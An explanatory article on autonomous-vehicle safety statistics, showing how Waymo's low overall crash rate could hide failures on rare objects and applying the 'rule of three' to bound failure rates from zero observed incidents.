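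IIHS concluded that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that federal crash data was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

### How a safe fleet can have a blind spot

A fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still have a serious weakness on rare objects. Suppose a fleet encounters one kind of object once in a million miles and hits it one time in ten. Over 271.3 million miles, it would encounter about 271 of these objects and hit 27. If one in 20 of those collisions injured someone, they would account for one or two of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. Correcting the fault would lower the injury crash rate by less than 1 per cent. Waymo's collision with the utility pole would not count as an injury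 crash, because nobody was hurt.

Average scores for planners can hide the same problem. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) warns that improving on average scenes may not reduce rare but dangerous failures, and that simulator scores can level off near human performance while such failures remain.

Waymo's cars have been in only three serious-injury crashes of any kind so far, so unfamiliar objects cannot have been a major cause of serious injury on the streets where the cars have driven. Training is only one part of the system that produced this record.

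### The rule of three

A fleet may also have no recorded failures with a given object because it has rarely encountered one. If the car fails with probability *p* each time, and the encounters are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

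Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which also gives the earlier figure of about 3,000 harmless encounters needed to rule out a risk of 0.001. The table applies it to an object that appears once in a million miles and uses exact values where the rule is too rough.

| Fleet mileage | Expected encounters | Highest failure rate not ruled out by zero failures |
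|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 26% |
| 50 million | 50 | 5.8% |
| 271.3 million | 271 | 1.1% |
| 3 billion | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Waymo's whole driverless mileage therefore could not rule out that its cars hit one in 100 of these objects. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would need more than 11 years to cover the 3 billion miles in the last row. If these objects appeared only once in 100 million miles, Waymo's cars would have encountered about three. A car that hit 63 per cent of them would still have a one in 20 chance of avoiding all three.

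Li and colleagues' planner drove 200 km without a takeover. Under the same rule, a test this short can exclude only rates above about one takeover per 67 km.

Combining different objects gives more encounters but, as with calibration, can hide a weakness with one kind. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare object, each appearing once in a million miles. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would encounter about 271,000 rare objects, and avoiding them all would rule out an average failure rate above about one in 90,000. Yet a car that hit one kind 1 per cent of the time and always avoided the other 999 would have an average failure rate of one in 100,000, which is below that limit.

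These calculations are optimistic because they include miles from before the planner's latest retraining. Ten million miles after a retraining, the new version will have encountered only about ten of each object. Encounters also may not be independent. Twenty cars from one fleet passing the same mattress in an afternoon provide much less evidence than 20 cars that each pass a different one.
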